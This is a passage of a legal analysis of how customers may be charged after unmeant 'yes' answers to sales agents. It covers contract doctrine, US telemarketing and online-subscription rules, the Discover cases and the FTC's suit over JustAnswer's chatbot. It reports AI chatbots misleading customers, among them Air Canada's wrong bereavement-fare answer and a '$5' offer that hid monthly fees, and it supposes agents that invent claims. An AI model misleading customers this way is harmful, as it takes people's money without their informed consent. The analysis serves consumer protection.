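American courts usually find a contract unconscionable only if the seller obtained it unfairly and its terms are unreasonably one-sided. The Walker-Thomas furniture company sold household goods on a complicated credit plan. Wilkinson-Ryan describes its sales practice as procedurally flawed, although the contract spelled out the terms and the customers did not claim that anyone had explicitly lied to them. English law requires that the stronger party exploited the weaker party's serious disadvantage in a morally culpable way, and that the bargain was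 bad enough to shock the court. In an 1862 case, a court set aside an ill, elderly man's sale of his property, which he had made in haste, without advice and for too little money.

Omar would pay $144 over his minimum year for a connection that works. If competitors charge about the same, no judge will find that price shocking. Unconscionability does little to help people who have been manipulated into buying something ordinary that they do not want. It is more useful against a single harsh term, such as a $500 fee for cancelling a $12 plan.

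### When the agent promises one thing and the terms say another

Instead of cancelling, a customer may want to hold the seller to what its agent said. Wilkinson-Ryan explains that under contract law, a party who breaks a promise owes its value, whether the promise was a lie or merely optimistic.

But suppose the agent tells Omar that he can cancel at any time, and he then accepts written terms with a one-year minimum. Under the parol evidence rule, a court will not enforce an earlier promise that contradicts a written contract if the parties meant the writing to be final. Businesses often add a merger clause, which declares that the document is the entire agreement. The rule applies to earlier written messages, including chats, as well as spoken promises. Omar could still use the chat as evidence of misrepresentation, but the company would reply that he was not justified in relying on a promise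 that the written terms contradicted.

Wilkinson-Ryan argues that contract doctrine helps dishonest sellers. A salesperson can make an attractive promise aloud, then cancel it in the written contract. Sellers can also include terms that no court would enforce, hoping that customers will obey them. Sellers lose nothing by including an illegal term if courts strike out only that term and keep the rest of the contract.

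The best-known decision on a chatbot's assurances went against the business. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page that said the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the request.

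In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

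The decision gives less protection than its fame suggests. The tribunal awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, which is a civil wrong separate from contract, and did not cancel the ticket purchase. Air Canada relied on its written conditions but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether they overrode what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other legal scholars, Low (2024) wondered whether those conditions included an entire-agreement clause and whether it would have been enforceable against a consumer. A company that produced its conditions could force a court to answer that question.

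In the United States, the Restatement of Consumer Contracts would give customers a clearer answer. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatement, which courts may choose to follow. Public Citizen's *ALI’s Proposed Restatement of Consumer Contracts* describes the draft as a "grand bargain" in which businesses get wide freedom to write terms that nobody reads, limited mainly by the rules on unconscionability and deception.

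Under section 7, a contract or term adopted as a result of a deceptive practice is unenforceable. A practice is deceptive if it has the *effect* of contradicting an important earlier promise in the standard terms, or of obscuring a charge. Morinigo, writing for the Institute, explains that section 9 presumes that standard terms are complete but allows earlier statements and promises to rebut that presumption. Omar could cite the agent's promise that he could cancel at any time. He could also argue that the ninth point of the moving checklist in his original chat obscured the monthly charge.

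### Many people blame the customer

Judges, jurors and arbitrators may have little sympathy for customers who did not read the terms. Wilkinson-Ryan surveyed 1,501 Americans, each of whom read about one misleading advertisement. A refrigerator advertised at $499 cost $623, car insurance that covered "everything" excluded broken windows, and a "no fee" bank account charged $9 a month to customers with low balances. Some participants saw small print that disclosed the catch, while the others saw only a vague reference to terms and conditions. The table gives their answers.

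| Participants who agreed that… | Refrigerator | Insurance | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement was misleading | 89.1% | 68.8% | 85.1% |
| The law should ban such advertising | 87.9% | 69.7% | 78.6% |
| The customer had agreed to the disputed term | 38.9% | 79.9% | 79.0% |
| The customer was to blame | 45.6% | 56.1% | 60.7% |
| The customer should get a refund or cancel freely | 61.7% | 33.5% | 24.9% |

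Most people wanted to ban the bank's advertisement, but only a quarter would let the misled customer out of the account. They were more sympathetic to the refrigerator buyer, perhaps because the seller had misstated the price itself. Wilkinson-Ryan offers this as a hypothesis, since the three stories differed in other ways. If it is right, an agent's "nothing to pay today" would trouble people more than a hidden exclusion. The survey covered advertisements, and people might judge a chatbot that answers questions more harshly. Customers who blame themselves are less likely to complain, so companies may hear from only a fraction of the people they mislead.

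### Faraoni's case for a new defence

Faraoni is mainly concerned with manipulation that involves no lies. In a hypothetical example, a father sleeps badly but has always refused medication. A company that sells sleeping pills studies his smartwatch data, posts and past purchases, and learns that he buys things when he fears for his baby's safety. It shows him real news stories about accidents involving tired parents. After several bad nights, he posts that he is about to take the baby on a long drive. He then sees an advertisement saying that a man must be strong to protect his family, and he buys the pills on a page where his details are already filled in.

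None of the existing grounds in English law for getting out of an agreement fits this case well. The company has not lied about the pills, and the father knows what he is buying. Nobody has threatened him, he has no relationship of trust with the seller, and the price is fair. Faraoni attributes the gap to the rule that a buyer's motive is legally irrelevant, because the manipulation consists of finding a motive and exploiting it. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (Faraoni, 2026) revisits the problem in light of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some AI manipulation but does not apply in Britain.

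Faraoni's thesis proposes that courts examine how a customer's motive was formed, even if he clicked "I agree". If he could point to a privacy policy that mentioned personalisation and profiling, the court would presume that the seller had manipulated him and that his consent was therefore defective. The seller could rebut these presumptions by giving the court access to its systems and its records of every interaction. Otherwise the contract would be "para-void", which means the law would treat it as never having existed, but only the manipulated customer could ask for this. Faraoni rejects ordinary cancellation because the same system might also manipulate the customer into keeping the deal. The later book *Contract Law and Computational Manipulation* adds proposals for legislation.

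This defence could put many ordinary sales in doubt. Good salespeople have always found out what moves a customer and appealed to it, and Faraoni accepts that this is allowed. The proposed difference is that a shopper notices a salesman's questions and can stop answering, whereas an AI system collects information without the shopper noticing and uses it far more precisely. But online shops routinely mention personalisation in their privacy policies, so a customer who had only grown tired of a $20 lamp could trigger the presumptions, and the shop would have to let others inspect its systems to defend the sale. Honest sellers would raise prices to cover that risk. Courts would also need a workable line between persuasion and manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

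The argument is also weaker for conversational agents than for hidden advertising. Omar can see the agent's questions and knows he is talking to his broadband company, though he may not know that the agent has instructions to sell him something. A narrower rule like section 7, against obscured charges and broken assurances, would help him without requiring a judge to work out his motives. It would not help the father in Faraoni's example, but that case depends on a system that can predict and steer one man's feelings with an accuracy that none of the persuasion experiments has shown.

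English courts may not need an entirely new doctrine. Latham & Watkins' *Mind the Bot* (2025) summarises a report in which the Financial Markets Law Committee considers English commercial law "technology-neutral" and able to adapt to AI. But that report concerns professional traders in wholesale markets, who can protect themselves better than ordinary users can.

### Which ground fits which kind of unmeant consent?

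| Kind of unmeant consent | Best arguments | Likely obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | The parties made no contract; otherwise section 10 or misrepresentation | The court limits section 10 to typing slips, or the customer has received a benefit |
| Misunderstood | Misrepresentation, or a mistake that the seller had reason to know about | Every statement was true, or the written terms contradicted it |
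| Pressured | Duress, undue influence or unconscionability | No threat, no relationship of trust and a fair price |
| Never given | The parties made no contract | The deployer's record contains a yes |

Customers who were pressured into consenting have the weakest position, because they usually knew what they were buying. Customers who didn't notice they were consenting, or who never consented, are generally better off denying that there was a contract than asking a court to undo one.

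### Why few customers would sue

In the United States, that choice can also decide who hears the case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), a customer who says that fraud makes the whole contract invalid must generally take that claim to an arbitrator if the contract has an arbitration clause. But a court normally decides whether the parties made a contract. Omar could therefore have to go to arbitration if he claims that the agent tricked him into agreeing, but stay in court if he claims that he never agreed. Even then, he may have to arbitrate if his original broadband contract has an arbitration clause broad enough to cover add-ons.

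The sums are also too small for most people to pursue alone. Omar's claim is worth at most $144 for the minimum year, less than a lawyer would charge to review it. Thousands of customers could share the cost through a class action, but companies often use arbitration clauses to rule that out. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax charged on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law prevented California from refusing to enforce an arbitration clause just for blocking class actions.

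The customer must then prove what the agent said. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and his case would have been much harder without it. Air Canada also failed to provide evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted the figure Moffatt had been given by phone. Few customers take screenshots of a support chat that seems to be going well, and fewer record their calls. Omar would need the full transcript, the agent's instructions and other customers' complaints to show that the company had reason to know that he had misunderstood. The company holds all of these, and small-claims courts and arbitrators usually give customers fewer ways to demand them than a full lawsuit would.

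## What does the law require before a yes on the phone can be charged?

A customer like Omar would struggle to prove what an agent told him, and would rarely have enough at stake to try. American rules on telephone sales therefore require the seller to get a particular kind of yes before charging anyone, and to keep proof of it. Regulators designed the core of these rules in 2003 to govern human callers who already had people's card details and needed only a recorded yes.

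### Charging people who never gave a card number

In an ordinary phone sale, the customer gets out a card and reads the number aloud. Some sellers can skip that step. They may have kept the number from an earlier purchase, or have a deal with a mortgage company to add the charge to its customers' bills. *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2003) is the statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, published with its amended rules on such calls. In it, the FTC concluded that people generally think of getting out a wallet and giving the number as the act of agreeing to buy. Without that step, a customer can finish the call believing that she hasn't bought anything yet.

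In a June 2002 telephone survey of 1,240 adults for AARP, an organisation for older Americans, only 30% knew that telemarketers could charge a card without getting its number from the customer.

One large bank's subsidiary processed 173,543 cancellations of club memberships and insurance policies in thirteen months, and 55% of the customers said they had never authorised the charge. Minnesota's attorney general also looked at when people with free trials cancelled. The largest cluster of cancellations came just after the trial ended, when the first charge appeared, although customers who understood the offer should often have cancelled before then. The timing alone does not prove that customers misunderstood, because people who understood the offer but forgot about it would also cancel when they saw the charge.

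Complaints revealed much less. The Illinois attorney general had received 146 complaints about Blitz Media, which sold buyers' club memberships, before suing the company. The lawsuit showed that Blitz Media had enrolled about 45,000 people in the state and that only about 8,000 were still active members. The other 37,000 or so had cancelled or disputed the charge, about 250 people for every complaint received before the lawsuit.

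The most useful evidence came from a telemarketing firm that was trying to reduce its high rate of returns. It changed its disclosures and had callers read at least four digits of the card number to the customer, but neither change ensured that customers knew they were buying. Complaints fell significantly only when callers asked customers to supply part of the number themselves, though the firm's lawyer gave the FTC no complaint figures. Sales were about 25% lower than when callers read out the digits, but the lost buyers probably included some who wanted the product but were unwilling to go and find their card.

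The FTC had proposed banning telemarketers from getting account details from anyone except the customer. Businesses objected that stored details save time and that some customers, such as people who reorder contact lenses every few months, expect sellers to keep them. The FTC replaced the proposed ban with narrower rules. It still thought it would be safest if sellers could charge only customers who gave their account number during the call.

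### Discover's courtesy calls

The credit-card company Discover already had its cardholders' card numbers, so it could charge them for add-ons without asking for a number. Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it in 2010 for charging people for add-ons they did not want, such as payment protection and credit monitoring. MPR News' *Minn.'s top lawyer sues Discover over charges* quotes a recording of a sales call that Swanson played to reporters. Near the end of the call, Brad Sparish, a business executive, asked, "I'm not automatically enrolled in this, am I?" The caller told him not to worry, because Discover would just post him some information and he was under "absolutely no obligation". Discover enrolled him anyway, at $29.99 a month, and he had to go through layers of management to cancel.

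Jill Amundson was just as careful. In a recording quoted by CBS News, she checked that she would have to fill out paperwork to enrol. The representative told her she could review the benefits at home and make her "final decisions there". Discover then charged her $181 over five or six months.

Other customers said yes, but not to a purchase. According to Courthouse News, Minnesota's complaint alleged that callers treated a "disclosure" as legal mumbo-jumbo they regretted having to read. They allegedly hurried through it, sometimes skipping words such as "enrollment", and took any "OK" or "yes" that followed as agreement. Chang (2012) reported on National Public Radio that investigators had found another version, in which the caller asked whether the customer would like some identity-theft protection with the card, the customer said "yeah", and a charge of about $10 a month followed. Omar's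 agent asked a similar question when it offered to make sure he stayed online.

Discover settled with Minnesota for $2 million, according to Holter's *Minnesota Discover Product Class Action Settlement*. Two federal regulators then ordered it to refund about $200 million to more than 3.5 million customers and pay a $14 million penalty (CFPB announcement of the order, 2012). Discover did not admit wrongdoing. The refunds went to nearly everyone who had paid for the add-ons over almost four years, including people who may have wanted them, so 3.5 million is not a count of people who agreed without meaning to.

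### From the opening words to the charge

The FTC's rules apply to sales campaigns that use interstate telephone calls. The current *Telemarketing Sales Rule*, as published in the eCFR, defines a telemarketer as any "person" who makes or receives sales calls, and a person can be a company. A business that uses an AI agent for its calls therefore appears to have the same duties as one that employs human callers.

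When the seller makes the call, it must promptly say who it is, that it is calling to sell something and what it is selling. Before the customer agrees to pay, it must clearly state the total cost, the quantity, any important conditions and any no-refund policy. If the offer has a negative option, meaning that the seller treats silence or a failure to cancel as agreement, the seller must also say that it will charge the customer unless she acts, when it will charge her and how she can prevent it.

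Every sale then needs the customer's *express informed consent*, both to the charge and to the account the seller will use. The FTC said in its 2003 statement that consent is express only if the customer states it clearly, so neither silence nor an ambiguous reply is enough. Consent is informed only if the customer has already received the required disclosures and can understand from them that she will have to pay, and how. Omar's "perfect", in answer to a question about Friday morning, would be neither express nor informed consent.

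A seller with preacquired account information must also identify the account clearly enough for the customer to know which one will be charged, and get her express agreement to charge it. The FTC also expects the seller to tell her that it already has her account number or can charge her without it. These requirements are stricter than contract law. A caller who says "sounds good" to a clearly priced backup plan has probably made a contract, but if nobody has mentioned which card will be charged, the seller is still not allowed to charge her stored card.

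The strictest requirements apply when a seller combines stored payment details with a free trial that turns into a paid plan unless the customer cancels. The seller must then get at least the last four digits of the account number from the customer, get her express agreement to charge that account, and record the entire call. As of 2003, every enforcement case that the FTC and the states had brought over stored payment details in telemarketing also involved such a trial.

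If Omar had received the offer by phone and could cancel during the free month, the agent would have had to say something like this: "We already have the card you pay your broadband bill with. Mobile Backup is free until 3 June. Unless you ring this number to cancel before then, we'll charge that card $12 a month for at least a year. If you want to buy it, please read me the last four digits of the card." He would be very unlikely to mistake that for a question about moving day. The agent must not read out the digits for him, because then he would only have to say yes again.

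The definition of a free trial covers plans that customers can avoid paying for by cancelling before the free period ends. A seller that locked customers in from the first day could argue that its harsher offer was not a free trial and so fell under a lighter rule, which requires the seller only to name the card and get the customer's agreement to charge it.

For some ways of paying, the seller also needs authorisation that it can verify later. It can get a signature, send written confirmation by post before it submits the charge, or record the customer's spoken authorisation. A recording must show clearly that the customer authorised the payment and received eight pieces of information:

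- an accurate description of what she is buying
- the number of payments, if there is more than one
- the date of each payment
- the amount of each payment
- her name
- which account will pay
- a phone number for questions that someone answers during business hours
- the date of her authorisation

A recording of a lone "yes" contains almost none of this.

A seller who has taken a customer's card number for one sale needs her consent again before charging it for another in the same call. The rule treats an upsell, an offer that follows an initial transaction, as a separate transaction that requires its own disclosures and consent. In one case the FTC describes, the defendants allegedly used cheap lighting products to get people to call, then sold them buyers' club memberships with a free trial.

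Sellers must keep records of consent for five years, up from 24 months at the start of 2024 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The record must include a copy of the request as the seller presented it and the customer's reply. A call centre with a fixed script can keep the script as its copy of the request. An AI agent generates new wording on each call, so its deployer would need the recording or an exact transcript. A log entry such as "Terms accepted 14:08" would not be enough.

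Sparish's call would have failed at most of these steps.

| What the rule requires | Sparish's call |
|---|---|
| Say promptly that the purpose is to sell | Swanson said that such calls often began as courtesy calls |
| State the cost and conditions before the customer agrees | Sparish found it hard to work out what the caller was selling |
| Explain that charges will start unless the customer acts | The caller told him that he had no obligation |
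| Get clear agreement to the charge | He asked whether he was enrolled, and the caller let him think that he wasn't |
| Name the account and get agreement to charge it | The quoted part of the call mentions no account |
| Keep the request and the reply | A recording survived, and Swanson played it to reporters |

The FTC could not have used the rule against Discover Bank, because banks are outside its authority. Minnesota relied on its own laws against consumer fraud and deceptive trade practices. An outside firm that sells by phone for a bank must follow the rule, so the rule could matter to companies that rent out AI voice agents.

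### A clear yes after a misleading call

The FTC required sellers to record the whole call when they combine stored payment details with a free trial, because a recording of only the end can make a misled customer seem to have agreed knowingly. Companies often record only the last minute of a sale, when a caller runs through the terms and asks the customer to confirm them. The FTC found that this "verification" typically followed a long pitch that had led people to think they were not committing to anything. One script told them that information was coming by post, "so you don't have to make a decision over the phone". Some callers explained that they were taping the confirmation to prevent clerical errors. A customer who believed all this would naturally say yes when asked to confirm.

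Even a full recording of a call protects the customer only if someone listens to it. Courthouse News reports Minnesota's allegation that Discover often settled disputes by looking at how long the customer had been enrolled, regardless of what the recording contained. A 55-year-old postal worker had paid more than $900 for payment protection. According to the complaint, the recording of his call showed that a telemarketer read him an incomprehensible disclosure and hung up without his agreeing to anything. For some customers, Discover could not produce a recording.

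AI agents could do better than Discover's callers at this final stage. An agent can read every disclosure clearly and at the same steady speed, unless its instructions or training lead it to mumble the word "enrollment." But a clear confirmation could make a sale look better than it was, because the customer may have formed her idea of the deal ten minutes earlier.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, had already faced this problem with "slamming", in which phone companies switched people to their service without permission. Companies could prove consent with a recording of the customer talking to an independent verifier. In *Protecting Consumers From Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2018), the FCC added a rule that a material misrepresentation on the sales call makes the customer's authorisation invalid, even if the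 verification appears valid. In one complaint that the FCC upheld two years later, a telemarketer had persuaded a woman to switch by falsely telling her that her carrier, Verizon, had gone out of business.

The order also covers important omissions, and the customer does not have to show that anyone meant to mislead her, which would suit a case where an AI agent made up a claim by itself. Once a customer makes a credible allegation, the company has to produce persuasive evidence against it, because it holds the scripts, the training materials and any recordings. The FCC decided not to make companies record their sales calls, mainly because of the cost. A company may therefore have a recording of the yes but not of the sales pitch, and that gap counts against the company.

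Of the American rules, the FCC's ban on slamming, or switching a customer's phone carrier without permission, best fits a yes won by misleading talk. But it covers only traditional wired phone service, not internet calling or most mobile service. In 2021, the FCC rejected a slamming complaint despite alleged misrepresentations because the new service ran over the internet. The FCC received more than 20,000 slamming complaints in 1998, but in the first half of 2025 it received none that described an actual slam. Its 2025 proposal asks whether the rules are still necessary. According to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes Elimination and Streamlining of Slamming and Truth in Billing Rules*, carriers would still have to avoid misrepresentation and bear the burden of proof under the proposed changes. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a final order.

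### Permission to call in the first place

Agreeing to receive a call is separate from agreeing to buy something during it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. A company therefore needs a person's prior express consent before an AI voice agent calls them, except for emergency calls and some others. For sales calls, FCC regulations require that consent to be in writing.

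The ruling matters because the FTC's own restriction on automated sales calls applies to "prerecorded" messages, and an agent that composes its replies during the call is arguably not playing a recording. The FTC's rule also treats a call as abandoned if the telemarketer does not connect it to "a sales representative" within two seconds of the customer's greeting, but the rule does not specify whether software can be a sales representative.

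Courts have since weakened the FCC's position. In January 2025, the Eleventh Circuit struck down a new FCC rule that would have required people to consent to calls from each seller separately, rather than from a long list of "partners" with one click. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a judge could disagree with the AI-voice ruling, though "artificial" is a natural word for a synthetic voice. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Act allows oral consent even where the FCC requires written consent. In those states, a casual spoken yes could be enough to let an AI agent make sales calls later.

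The FCC has also made it easier for companies to keep calling after someone objects. Under a rule adopted in 2024, telling a company to stop one kind of automated call or text would have stopped the others too. That rule never took effect (Gayed, 2026, *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*). Under the replacement, effective from 25 November 2026, a company may treat an objection to one category of informational message as applying only to that category. Someone can stop payment reminders and still get fraud alerts, which many people would want. But companies may also designate an exclusive method for withdrawing consent, so a customer who tells the agent to stop calling may not have used the right one. The FCC is considering more changes, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*.

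Meeting these requirements does not make a sale valid. Someone who agreed in writing to receive AI sales calls may still misunderstand an offer made on one. The 1991 Act does not protect a customer who calls a company and reaches its AI agent, because the company did not place the call.

### Binding only after written confirmation

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets member countries require a signature or written consent for phone sales. In countries that do, a spoken yes does not bind the consumer. France uses this option for sales calls made by the trader. Germany has its own, narrower rule that most household energy contracts must be in text form. Britain did not adopt the option while it was an EU member. Consumers who buy by phone in the EU or Britain usually have 14 days to withdraw, but they can use that right only if they realise they have bought something.

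In France, a customer who does nothing after the call has bought nothing, but under the US Telemarketing Sales Rule, a seller may mail her a written summary and then submit the charge, leaving her to object if the summary is wrong. The FTC found that many people never received such mailings or threw them away as junk, so it banned this kind of confirmation for sales that combine stored payment details with a free trial.

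A French-style rule would have protected Sparish and Amundson, since both believed they would decide after reading something at home. It would also help people who feel pressed during a call, because they could simply not reply. The drawback is that some customers who want the product will never get round to signing. The telemarketing firm that asked for card digits lost about a quarter of its sales, and signing after the call takes more effort than giving card digits.

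Sellers can also undermine the delay. An agent could text a link during the call and say, "Just tap that for me and we're done." The customer would be signing on a small screen, still under the agent's influence, while the agent waited. Making sellers wait until the next day would prevent this, but it would inconvenience someone who needs a working phone that night. The French rule applies only to calls that the trader makes, so it would not cover a customer who called for help and was sold a subscription.

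### Where the phone rules stop

The Telemarketing Sales Rule also exempts calls that a customer makes without any prompting from the seller, as well as many calls in response to advertisements, but it does not exempt upsells. If Omar had rung his broadband company about his router, his protection could depend on whether asking a question counts as an "initial transaction", a term the rule does not define. The company could argue that he had not bought anything before it made the offer. Omar could answer that he had called about one thing and the company had used the call to sell him another, which is the practice the upselling provisions address. His reading makes more sense, since otherwise a customer who wanted only help would have less protection than one who had called to buy something.

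The rule is also less strict for card payments. A seller does not need the verifiable authorisation, with its eight recorded facts, if the customer pays with a credit or debit card that federal law already protects against unauthorised charges. Discover billed credit cards, so this requirement would have given Sparish no extra protection even if Discover had not been a bank. The seller still needs express informed consent for card payments, but it does not have to record the whole call unless the sale involves a free trial and stored payment details. Without a recording, the customer may have only the seller's account of what was said.

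The rule does not cover some businesses. Besides banks, the FTC's 2003 statement lists credit unions, state-regulated insurance businesses and telecoms companies acting as common carriers, meaning those that offer basic communications services to the public. A company like Omar's might try to rely on that last exemption. These businesses can still face action from other regulators or under state laws, as Discover did.

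Customers can rarely enforce the rule themselves. A private person can sue under the federal telemarketing law only if she has lost more than $50,000, far more than anyone would lose on a $12 backup plan. Suing over the call itself is easier, because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets someone who receives an unlawful AI call claim $500 for it, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

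The telemarketing rule's largest gap for conversational agents is text chat. The rule defines telemarketing as a campaign that uses telephones and involves more than one interstate telephone call, and a website chat involves no call, even if the customer types on a phone. The storage company's chatbot could therefore charge a card saved two years earlier without following the rule, although federal law on online subscriptions would still require consent. If the company had phoned the woman to sell her the same plan, it would have had to tell her which card it meant to charge and get her clear agreement to use it. A voice agent inside an app is harder to classify because it sounds like a phone call but may use only an internet connection, and the rule does not define "telephone".

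## How do regulators treat consent obtained through misleading design?

The federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA, covers the storage company's text chat because it applies to negative options sold over the internet. Sellers must clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms before they obtain the customer's billing information, get her express informed consent before they charge her, and give her a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

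The storage chatbot failed the first two duties because it disclosed no terms before it charged the card. The company might object that the first duty makes no sense here, because it had obtained the woman's card number two years before it had anything to disclose. That objection would not apply to the second duty, which depends on when the seller charges the card.

ROSCA is stricter with sellers that approach a customer just after she has bought something on another company's website. They must get the full account number from her, and the first company may not give it to them. This rule is close to the ban the FTC considered for telemarketers and dropped in 2003. The rule does not apply to a company that charges its own customer's stored card, as the storage company and Omar's broadband company both did.

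The FTC Act has an older and much wider ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, even if no one meant to mislead them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test depends on the medium, so the Act covers an agent that misleads someone into a single $200 purchase, whether by text or by voice. ROSCA would not cover that purchase because it does not renew.

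ROSCA makes it easier for the FTC to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not get refunds under the provision it had long used to sue deceptive companies directly in court. A breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek refunds and, if the company knew or should have known its conduct was prohibited, civil penalties. Customers cannot sue under ROSCA themselves and depend on the FTC or a state attorney general to enforce it.

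### "Join JustAnswer for $5"

In January 2026 the FTC used both laws against JustAnswer and its chief executive, Andrew Kurtzig. JustAnswer is the question-and-answer service that had failed to enforce its terms in *Godun*. This is the closest American case to the storage example because a chatbot made the offer.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes how a customer goes through the purchase. Someone with a sick pet searches for a vet, clicks an advertisement, and lands on a page with a chatbot, usually called Pearl, which is presented as the vet's assistant. On a phone, the chat fills the screen. The customer cannot reach an expert without using it.

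Pearl asks about the animal, then offers "a secure form to join JustAnswer for $5 (fully-refundable)" and says it will brief the vet while the user fills in the form. On a computer, the form opens next to the chat, and Pearl's message stays on the screen while the user types in a card number. On a phone, the form opens directly below the message. Small text between the card fields and a large "Confirm now" button states that clicking means agreeing to the join fee and a monthly membership fee, "today and each month until I cancel". The monthly fee was $39 in the March 2025 version. JustAnswer charges both fees at once. The join fee has been $1 or $5, and the monthly fee has ranged from $28 to $125.

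The small print was true, but the FTC argues that it did not correct the impression left by the chat. The agency says customers were unlikely to notice it, because it was smaller than almost anything else on the page, and that those who did were unlikely to understand it, because it "flatly contradicts" the offer beside it. A customer-service supervisor who tried the process in 2022, after Kurtzig asked for feedback, reported that the charge was easy to miss because customers assumed they already knew the total cost. Someone who has just read a price in the chat has little reason to look for another one in the form.

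The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in this case, accepted similar reasoning in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006). The defendants had mailed cheques, usually for $3.50, to homes and small businesses. They disclosed in small print that cashing the cheque meant agreeing to pay for monthly internet access. About 225,000 recipients cashed or deposited one, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. The court held that the mailing's overall impression could mislead people even though it contained a truthful disclosure.

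PPC Land (2026) describes Pearl's messages as pre-scripted, so a language model did not invent the price. That made the FTC's job easier, because a screenshot of one chat could represent all of them. The legal argument would still apply if an agent had composed the same sentence itself, because the deception test depends on the customer's impression, which would have been equally false.

### What the company knew

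In 2021 JustAnswer compared two versions of Pearl's last message, one offering to let people join "for only $1" and the other "for only $1 plus a monthly plan". According to the FTC, the longer version significantly reduced sign-ups. In one-to-one interviews, the researchers found that most people who saw the longer version recognised that they would be joining a paid membership immediately, and that fewer understood this from the shorter one. Kurtzig and the company chose the shorter version.

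This test is better evidence that people agree to things they do not mean to agree to than the experiments on AI persuasion are, because real customers were spending their own money and only four words changed. The interviews suggest that many people left because they now understood the offer, though some may have been put off by the longer sentence. The complaint does not give the size of the drop, so we cannot tell from the test what share of JustAnswer's customers had misunderstood.

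The complaints do not settle that either. Between February 2020 and July 2024, the company's own staff tagged 679,035 complaints as coming from people unaware of the recurring membership, but some of those people may have understood the terms and said otherwise to get a refund. In 2022, about 238,000 customers, more than 8% of active users, disputed a charge with their card company, and more than 115,000 of them called it fraudulent.

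Card networks penalise merchants with too many formal disputes, known as chargebacks. In 2022 JustAnswer used a service that automatically refunded 76% of would-be chargebacks, which kept the company out of the networks' monitoring programmes, according to an internal presentation. Meanwhile, its staff refused half of the refund requests they had labelled "payment confusion". Customers who disputed a charge through their bank therefore had a better chance of a refund than those who asked the company, and the networks saw fewer chargebacks than they otherwise would have.

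Larger print does not seem to have solved the problem. From late 2022 until about mid-2024, one version of the form showed the monthly fee in a subheading above the card fields. The FTC alleges that customers kept complaining in consistently high numbers, and treats this as evidence that no disclosure on the form was clear enough while the chat contradicted it. This is plausible, but the FTC's complaint does not break the numbers down by version, so the subheading may have helped somewhat. After that period, JustAnswer moved the fee into the small print.

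Some of this became public only in April 2026, when the FTC filed an unredacted complaint after a judge's order (MLex, *Redacted ROSCA complaint against JustAnswer unsealed by US judge*, 2026).

### JustAnswer's reply

JustAnswer denies breaking the law. MLex's *JustAnswer moves to dismiss US FTC's ROSCA complaint over misleading subscription signups* (2026) summarises the company's motion to dismiss. The company argues that the payment page clearly discloses the fee, the renewal and the timing of the charges next to the button, so customers who complete the purchase have given express informed consent. It also accuses the FTC of adding formatting requirements to ROSCA that Congress did not write. A spokesman said the company publishes its prices "upfront" and makes cancelling simple, according to Michigan Public's *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'* (2026).

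The company has a reasonable point about the form. ROSCA does not define "clearly and conspicuously" or "express informed consent", and the text above the button gives the price in bold and explains what a click will do, which is more than Godun's page did. A judge who looked only at the form might well find that it created a contract.

But the customer saw the form beside a message with a different price, from an assistant she had to talk to. If a clear form were enough, a deployer could let its agent promise anything and then correct it in the last paragraph before the button. Kumar (2026), in *A New Year, A New FTC Subscription Action*, reads the suit as a sign that regulators have moved beyond looking for missing disclosures and now also examine the placement, timing and context of the disclosures companies do make. Kumar advises companies to review everything that chatbots and AI agents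 tell customers on the way to a purchase.

The judge had not ruled on the motions to dismiss by 30 June 2026, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). The FTC is seeking refunds, civil penalties and an order against the practices. Australia's consumer regulator brought a similar case in September 2025 over a join fee of AU$2 and monthly charges of AU$50 to AU$90.

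### How much the design of a screen matters

JustAnswer did not publish its tests, but researchers have published experiments on visual designs. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered large samples of Americans an identity theft protection plan that was free at first and then had a monthly fee. The plan did not exist, but participants had reason to think they would have to pay for it.

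One group could simply accept or decline. A second group faced mild dark patterns. Its first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and anyone who chose "Other options" had to say they did not want to protect their data. A third group had to get through more screens about identity theft, with a timer on each, and then answer a confusing question about whether they were sure.

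| Design | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
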